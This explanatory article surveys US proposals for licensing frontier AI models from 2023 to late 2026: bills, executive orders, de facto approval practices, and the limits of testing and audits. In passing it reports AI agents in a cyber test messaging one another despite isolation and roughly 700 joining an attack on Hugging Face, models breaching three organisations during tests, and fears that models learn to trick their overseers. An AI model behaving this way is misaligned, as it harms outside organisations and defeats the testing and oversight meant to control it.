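# Federal licensing of frontier AI in the United States: the proposals, the labs' part in drafting them, and the charge that they would protect incumbents

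## What a federal AI licence is and how the idea reached Congress

A federal AI licence would be permission from the United States government that a company must have before it trains, releases or operates one of the most capable AI models. The government already requires similar approval before a company can operate a nuclear power station or sell a prescription drug. No such licence exists for AI. Members of Congress have proposed versions of one since 2023, along with several less strict measures, and people often don't distinguish between the two in public debate.

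Five companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train most of the leading American models, and some of their chief executives have asked the government to regulate them. Critics suspect that these executives are trying to keep competitors out. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what a given law would require, of whom, and when.

### Five instruments

Harrow is an imaginary AI developer. In January it decides to build its largest model yet. It trains the model from March to August, tests it in September, and puts it on sale on 1 October. The following April a criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

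Harrow would first have to register, in January or March. The company tells a government office who it is, what it is training and where its computers are. The office keeps the record and may ask questions, but it has no power to refuse.

Disclosure comes later, usually around the October release and at intervals after it. Harrow publishes facts about its training data, its test results and any serious accidents, or gives them to the government in confidence. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of March 2026, a disclosure bill, would make the developers of the largest models publish certain facts about how they train them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). A pure disclosure law does not require the model to be safe, so Harrow could publish alarming test results, sell the model anyway and still comply.

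Under an audit rule, an outside auditor reads Harrow's records, questions its staff and judges whether the company has done what it claims. The auditor may be a civil servant or a government-approved private firm, which some bills call an independent verification organisation. Audits can take place once a year or before each release. Depending on the bill, a bad report may lead to a fine, an order to fix the fault, or no penalty beyond embarrassment.

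A licence in the strict sense requires approval in advance. Harrow would submit its model in September and would no longer choose its own release date. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill of this type, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The fine for going ahead without clearance would be $1 million a day, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). If Harrow sold its model without approval from October to the end of December, it would owe $92 million. Other designs would license the company instead of the model, or would license the training run, in which case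 Harrow's wait would begin in January.

Liability law requires nothing of Harrow until April, when the hospital sues. If the law imposes a duty of care, the hospital must show that Harrow failed to take reasonable steps against a harm it could have foreseen. Under strict liability, Harrow pays for the damage however careful it was. Either way, a court decides after the harm has happened, and the prospect of that judgment is supposed to make Harrow cautious in September.

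People easily mistake the sixth power, halt power, for a licence. It lets an official or a court stop a model's release or use. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, would give the Secretary of Commerce such a power over any model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the official does nothing, Harrow's model stays off the market if it needs a licence, but stays on the market if the official has only a halt power.

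Most real proposals combine several of these, and a bill's title is a poor guide to the mixture.

### The terms the bills use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because the models that fit this description change every few months, drafters of legislation usually define them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to build the model. This is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one operation on decimal numbers. A recurring threshold is 10^26 FLOPs, a one followed by twenty-six zeros. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Representative Trahan (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

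A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, but nobody knows what the model can do until it exists. A rule that applies to training therefore more or less has to use compute, or else the company's revenue or spending. A rule that applies to release can use tests of capability, as President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 does. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their skill at cyber operations.

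A safety framework is a developer's written commitment to test its models for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and to apply certain safeguards when a model reaches set levels of capability. Some companies call theirs a responsible scaling policy. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily. Congress could require them and punish companies that break their own, without requiring officials to approve models.

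Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and it can be broad or narrow. The draft Great American AI Act would displace state rules that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years unless Congress renews the provision, but would leave state laws of general application in place, as DLA Piper explains in *US Federal*. A federal "floor" displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to set such a floor, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). For a company that must now comply with several states' laws, the choice between these two forms of preemption may matter more than anything else in a bill.

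Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, rather than the public. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. A regulator that lacks its own experts may hire them from the industry, or borrow the industry's tests, and come to see the problem as the industry does. Critics of AI licensing fear that it would lead to capture, and some warn of a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit output, fix prices or keep out new firms so that all of them gain.

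### 2023: the proposal and the reporting rule

The idea of a federal AI licence reached Congress through Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, a company that would have needed one. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make. Altman's first proposal, in the rush transcript published as *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), was a federal agency that would license every project beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. According to an Associated Press report that PBS carried with *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before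 Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), he proposed that the licensing body could be American or global.

He also described who should be exempt from licensing. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest boundary would be an amount of compute, which the government could raise or lower as algorithms improved, but that he preferred a boundary based on capability. When Ossoff pressed him, he gave two examples of such capabilities, manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the boundary would continue under a different, lighter framework. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency. He had in mind the systems that might follow on the way to artificial general intelligence.

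Both sides of the later dispute can find support in Altman's testimony. He asked for rules that would bind his own company and spare smaller ones, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to crush competitors. Yet when Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman answered that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people who were qualified. An industry leader helping to choose the regulator is close to a textbook example of regulatory capture, whatever his motives.

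The other witnesses did not all agree with Altman. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, went at least as far as he did. Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any product was released to a hundred million people, and an agency to monitor the product afterwards with the power to recall it. But the established technology companies were divided on licensing from the first day, and Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted it. Her company favoured "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, enforced by existing agencies. When questioned by Senator Lindsey Graham, who had compared AI to nuclear power and thought a licence the simplest answer, she conceded only that some tools might need one.

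On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, followed the hearing with a one-page framework, published by Blumenthal's office, that contains all five instruments. Companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To obtain a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. Developers would disclose information on training data, accuracy and safety to users and to companies deploying their systems, and would give independent researchers access to data. People harmed by a model could sue, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from suits over what their users post,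 does not protect AI companies. The senators also foresaw the risk of capture and wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff because of the "revolving door" between regulators and industry.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He and Hawley introduced a bill two years later, but its scope was narrower. Before that, in the spring of 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King circulated a narrower framework of their own. It would have placed only the very largest models under federal oversight, and only to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, according to the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

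President Biden acted before Congress did. His Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, powerful "dual-use" models, meaning models with both civilian and military or criminal applications. Each company had to report its training plans and the security around them, who owned the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

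Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At full speed, a cluster with exactly that capacity would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical speed, so they would take longer.

In the terms used above, the order combined registration with confidential disclosure. It gave the government no power to refuse a release. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president authority over industry for national defence. Congress had not voted on the reporting rule, which made the order easy to undo. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The 10^26 figure reappears in later bills, including the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025.

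### 2025: the attempts to bar state laws

By the spring of 2025, both the mood in Washington and Altman's testimony had changed. Appearing before the Senate again that May with executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, he praised the American spirit of innovation and warned against making "a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier. The debate in Congress was now about whether to stop the states from regulating AI.

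Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that summer's budget bill. Microsoft and Meta treated it as a top priority, and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents included legislators from all fifty states, forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent, reached a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have cut the term to five years and exempted certain state laws, but the deal collapsed during the voting. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025,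 according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The White House tried again in the autumn, through the annual defence bill, but lawmakers left the language out. Axios, in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), counted this as the administration's second major defeat of the year on the issue. Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, and in March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a legislative framework that would override state laws.

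The moratorium would have freed AI companies from state rules without imposing federal ones. After it failed twice, a federal law with real duties became the most likely route to a single national standard. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that industry was asking Washington to lead on transparency rules, so that companies could follow one guideline instead of several from states such as California, New York and Colorado.

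### 2026: incidents, an election and a deadline

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers may decline to take part. Although the order disclaims mandatory licensing, the report also noted that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber skills.

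Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI traced the attack to its own systems a week later and published its account in August as the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had been taking part in a test of cyber skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. In its own investigation that month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had been exchanging messages and that some 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

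These incidents added urgency and drew attention to loss of control, but it would be too much to say that they produced the current bills. The transparency bill dates from March. The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, two days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, so its main provisions are very unlikely to have been a response. Crowell & Moring expect the next Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity because of the breaches, and list new rights to sue over hacking by AI agents among the proposals. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal and external safety auditors. Trump has spoken of "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

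The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, and the more than forty ballot measures that voters passed were all about data centres, whose demand for electricity and water worries people who have no view on frontier models. An AP-NORC poll in September is more relevant, since it found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Neither figure shows that voters want a licence in particular.

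As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal AI licence and no general federal requirement for frontier developers to register, disclose or submit to audit. The competing bills range from published commitments with outside auditors, through compulsory testing before release, to a ban on superintelligence (AI beyond human level) and a pause in advanced development until Congress has created a new agency. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Lawmakers have not settled whether federal rules should override state rules. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.

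The present bills are also short of time, because any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when this Congress ends. The next Congress, the 120th, sits in January 2027. Crowell & Moring see a chance of action on AI chip exports in the remaining weeks, but do not predict the same for frontier-model rules. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, and the Democratic majorities will be too small to pass them alone. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most legislation, and will not have the two-thirds majority in either chamber needed to override a veto from Trump.

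## The case for government approval of frontier models

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms from frontier models can't be remedied afterward, so the government can prevent them only by examining models before release. A hospital can rebuild its systems and sue after a criminal uses a model to break into its network, but no court judgment can undo the release of a contagious virus that a terrorist used a model to help make and spread. A model is also hard to recall once its developer has published its weights, because strangers will have copied it before any court or regulator acts.

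Anderljung and colleagues made an early scholarly version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly in frontier models, so a developer may not know what it has built. They added that misuse is hard to stop once a model is in use, and that its capabilities are hard to keep from spreading to others. They concluded that governments needed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and some way to make companies comply. Licensing was only one of the ways they considered, so the paper supports enforceable standards more firmly than licensing.

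Supporters also argue that developers do not bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, is worth $50 billion, and its new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but Harrow cannot pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $500 million. If six more months of safety work would remove the danger but cost Harrow $2 billion in lost sales, Harrow does better financially by releasing the model at once, even though the delay would prevent five times as much expected damage as it cost. Larger damages awards would not change this calculation, because Harrow would already be bankrupt.

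Competition gives AI developers a reason to hurry even if all of them would rather go slower, because one that holds a model back for safety may lose customers to one that does not. A licence would make them all wait. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to be enough, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he compared AI with social media, whose companies Congress left to regulate themselves. Schiff, who wrote a licensing bill, also warned against regulation that would "lock in monopolies", so he shares at least part of the critics' worry.

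Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace an official review, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly lists classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons among the things that no private firm can replicate. A tester who has never seen the classified research on a pathogen may not recognise a model's dangerous answer about it.

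The case for approval depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is. In Harrow's example, the six-month delay is worth its $2 billion only if the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster is above 0.2 per cent, and nobody knows how to measure a probability like that. In September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four, as AP reported, but he was speaking of AI as a whole and not of any single model. The argument also covers only harms that are both very large and hard to reverse, so it gives no reason to license models that can't cause them.

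### What each bill would require, and when

The incident that most alarmed Congress occurred in July, when OpenAI agents running on an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face during a test. A licence that applied only to public release would not have prevented the attack, so the bills' differences over when the government would step in are important.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, would apply before a model is sold. It would require any developer whose system crossed a compute threshold to undergo Energy Department tests, according to Biometric Update. The fine for not complying would be $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year, which a company that expected to earn billions from a model might choose to pay.

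Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one after a substantial modification, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead without approval if the NSA missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. Another bill, which Senator Cruz blocked, would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models.

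Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, is closer to a licence in the strict sense. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, explains that a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluations, but independent verification organisations, the private auditors described earlier, would carry them out. The government would need fewer testers of its own, but its approval would be only as reliable as the auditors' findings.

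The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before it went on sale, so the bill could cover a case like the Hugging Face attack. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for some of what their models do unprompted. Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their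 systems go into wide use.

SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with pacing, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models gain capability or on the inputs used to build them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect let CAISI forbid AI research that runs without people. Amodei has asked for something similar. The legislative outline he published on 30 November includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, along with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

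Most of SAFE's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, although the Secretary of Commerce would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators would start work in September 2028. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking skills prompted the June executive order, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Similar events could happen several times before the main provisions applied.

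Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and require permission before development starts. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company would need authorisation to develop or distribute a qualifying advanced model, and then approval to deploy it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that companies would have to suspend their advanced work until the regulators had written safety requirements.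 Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with no authorisation available. The ban's weak point is its definition of the term, which, according to the sponsors' summary quoted by WLRN, covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" as well as systems able to dominate humans. Computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so, as TechRadar points out, regulators would have to decide when a model had surpassed people at enough tasks to count. A developer could face prison depending on that decision. Casar argues, against those who would only slow development, that the country must ban any AI "too powerful for humans to control".

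The AI Kill Switch Act, often discussed alongside these bills, does not require approval. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Department of Homeland Security would require operators of the largest systems to keep the means to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion, twenty times the Hawley-Blumenthal fine. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate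 attempts to make a model misbehave. As written, it might therefore not apply to the Hugging Face attack.

Several related proposals would give the government a say but don't exactly follow any of these designs. A 2024 Senate bill, published by the U.S. Congress, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models as well as certain chips and rented computing. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act of July 2026 would establish a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Senate negotiators want to combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal would license whole companies through federal charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's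 *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

| Bill | When the government would step in | Who would test or report | What the developer would need | Timing and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Before sale | Department of Energy | Clearance through the testing programme | $1 million a day |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Before release or a substantial update | NSA | To carry out the NSA's recommendations | 30 days, with a possible 30 more; release allowed if the government is late |
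| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Before release | Independent verification organisations | Approval | No release until approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside the company | To meet federal safety standards and avoid a blocking order | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months; civil penalties |
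| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Before development and again before deployment | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Authorisation, then approval; none available for superintelligence | Advanced work suspended until rules exist; up to 20 years in prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | After an incident | The company reports to Homeland Security | The means to shut its system down | Report within 15 days; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

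### Approval without a statute

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The claim is surprising because the administration's executive order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licence. An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked developers for up to 90 days' access to their models. The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The final order cut the access period to 30 days. Participation is voluntary, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release timetables.

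The first test of how voluntary the system was came ten days after signing, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked export power to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiation. This chronology comes from a letter that five Democratic senators, including Schiff, sent to the administration on 3 August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). The department reserved the right to reconsider when it rescinded the controls, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

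OpenAI was next. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, which Altman said was at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites both events. It argues that no single step created a licensing system but that together they amount to one, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That account of OpenAI's motive is an inference, but a reasonable one because the two events were only two weeks apart.

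In early August the administration reportedly completed the review framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. The framework is said to cover closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with a briefing on it told Fortune that neither term had a clear definition (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves developers little time to fix a serious fault before the planned release.

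The White House has since added a second system, based on the safety auditors that six companies accepted in the voluntary September accord. AP reports that the accord leaves open later regulation. Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that the force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. No statute backs that deadline, but a company that missed it would have broken a promise to the president and might worry that the government would use export controls again.

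The claim that MONITOR would formalise existing practice is partly right. With GPT-5.6, the government asked for a limited launch and later agreed to a wide one, which is roughly what would happen under a licence. But the Anthropic case is closer to a power to halt models, since the Commerce Department acted on models already in use. The evidence for a settled practice also comes mainly from two companies' models in one summer. And MONITOR would do more than formalise that practice. Private auditors would test the models, whereas the June order relies on classified benchmarks run by security agencies. Above all, a statute would turn a request that a company may in theory refuse into a legal duty.

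Some supporters see the administration's behavior as a reason to pass a law. The five senators wanted to know what standards it applied, which officials decided, and how a company could rebut their evidence or appeal. They argued that customers who could lose an American model without notice might switch to Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could abuse its power by holding back one company's model while approving a rival's, or by giving one political party early access before an election. A licensing law would not remove that danger, and could increase it by giving officials clearer authority. The think tank therefore wants any power to restrict a model to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

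### What a test can settle

An official must either grant or refuse a licence, but tests of AI models often provide too little evidence for either decision. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of every 10,000. A tester who sets it 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet if customers then give it a million tasks, it will misbehave about 100 times. This assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Common Dreams reports that some industry employees fear their newest models are learning to trick the people overseeing them. If so, a clean test result would be even weaker evidence that a model is safe.

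*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that favours outside checks, proposes a scale of assurance levels to standardise what different audits "can and cannot conclude". It also recommends examining the company as well as the model, including its information security, its internal use of models and the way it makes safety decisions. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

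A bad result can be just as hard to interpret. The administration later described the concern behind its June action against Anthropic as a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Almost any model may have a flaw like that. The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak, or a fault the developer could fix, from a capability that made a model too dangerous to release. If a licensing law didn't answer that question, companies would have to guess.

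The objection is strongest against a licence that certifies a model as safe. It is weaker against one that only blocks models with known, serious and unrepaired dangers, because a test that finds such a danger gives good grounds for refusal even if a clean test proves little. Approval can also come with conditions, as the partial return of Mythos 5 to trusted partners did, and the NSA's recommendations under the American AI Security Act could work in the same way. A mandatory review also gives the tester some power over the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has said that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A power to refuse release would be one such tool, though the government would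 still need better tests to use it well.

### Whether an agency could decide in time

The other practical objection is that the government might not have enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint, argues that a requirement of this kind would constrain labs only to the extent that CAISI has the people and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also questions the assumption that private assessors should do the testing, since that industry would have to start from scratch. It suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent. That favours SAFE's embedded evaluators over MONITOR's private auditors, at least while there are so few labs.

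The number of reviews could be small. If five labs each submitted six models or substantial updates a year, the agency would have 30 to review. It would have two or three reviews under way at a time if each took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. A small expert team could perhaps manage that. But releases tend to bunch together, and a review that uncovers something alarming will need more people. A broad reading of "substantial modification" would also quickly raise the number of reviews, since developers update their models often.

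Events in 2026 suggest that officials can decide quickly when they want to. The reported green light for GPT-5.6 came 12 days after its limited launch, and the Anthropic dispute lasted 18 days. Both periods are well within the 30 days of the American AI Security Act. But both cases were prominent and had the attention of senior officials, who worked without published standards or any formal right of appeal. A lawful process with written reasons and a chance to reply would probably be slower.

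Congress would also have to decide whether a model can be released when its review is late. Under the American AI Security Act, an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing its deadline. If no model could be released without approval, the same staff shortage would keep safe models off the market, and a small company with one product could run out of money while it waited. A larger testing budget would reduce both risks, but it would have to be in place before the first model arrived for review.

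## The case for audited safety commitments without a licence

If no test can reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a government that has to approve every model will often be guessing. Supporters of audited commitments want Congress instead to require each developer to publish its own plan for dangerous capabilities, have outsiders check that it follows the plan, and report serious incidents quickly. The government could stop a model in an emergency but would not approve each release.

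Part of the argument is that the science is changing fast. A test that Congress wrote into law in 2027 could be obsolete by 2029, whereas developers can revise their safety plans as methods improve. If several companies publish different plans, outsiders can also compare them and learn which methods catch real problems. And because developers don't need approval to release a model, an understaffed agency cannot keep a safe one off the market.

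The approach also has wide political support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already back disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Supporters of licensing reply that an audit report is no use after an irreversible disaster. The force of this objection depends largely on how gradually dangerous capabilities emerge. Auditors would have time to notice a capability that builds up over several models, and officials would have time to act, but only a check before release would catch one that appears suddenly in a single model.

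### How a responsible scaling policy works

A responsible scaling policy is a set of conditional promises. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, chooses tests for it, lists the safeguards a model with that capability must have, and states what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready.

In 2025, one level of Anthropic's policy concerned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this level if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use such a weapon. Anthropic tested for this by asking the model about the difficult steps, having specialists probe it, and comparing people who planned with its help to people who had only the internet. Anthropic would not release a model at this level without stronger protection against misuse, including automatic filters for dangerous answers, and tighter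 security against theft of its weights. In May 2025 it applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4, though its tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the model had reached this level.

Anthropic responded sensibly to the unclear result in that case by adding protections instead of waiting for proof. But it had chosen which capability to test for, how to test for it and which safeguards to use, and it judged the result itself.

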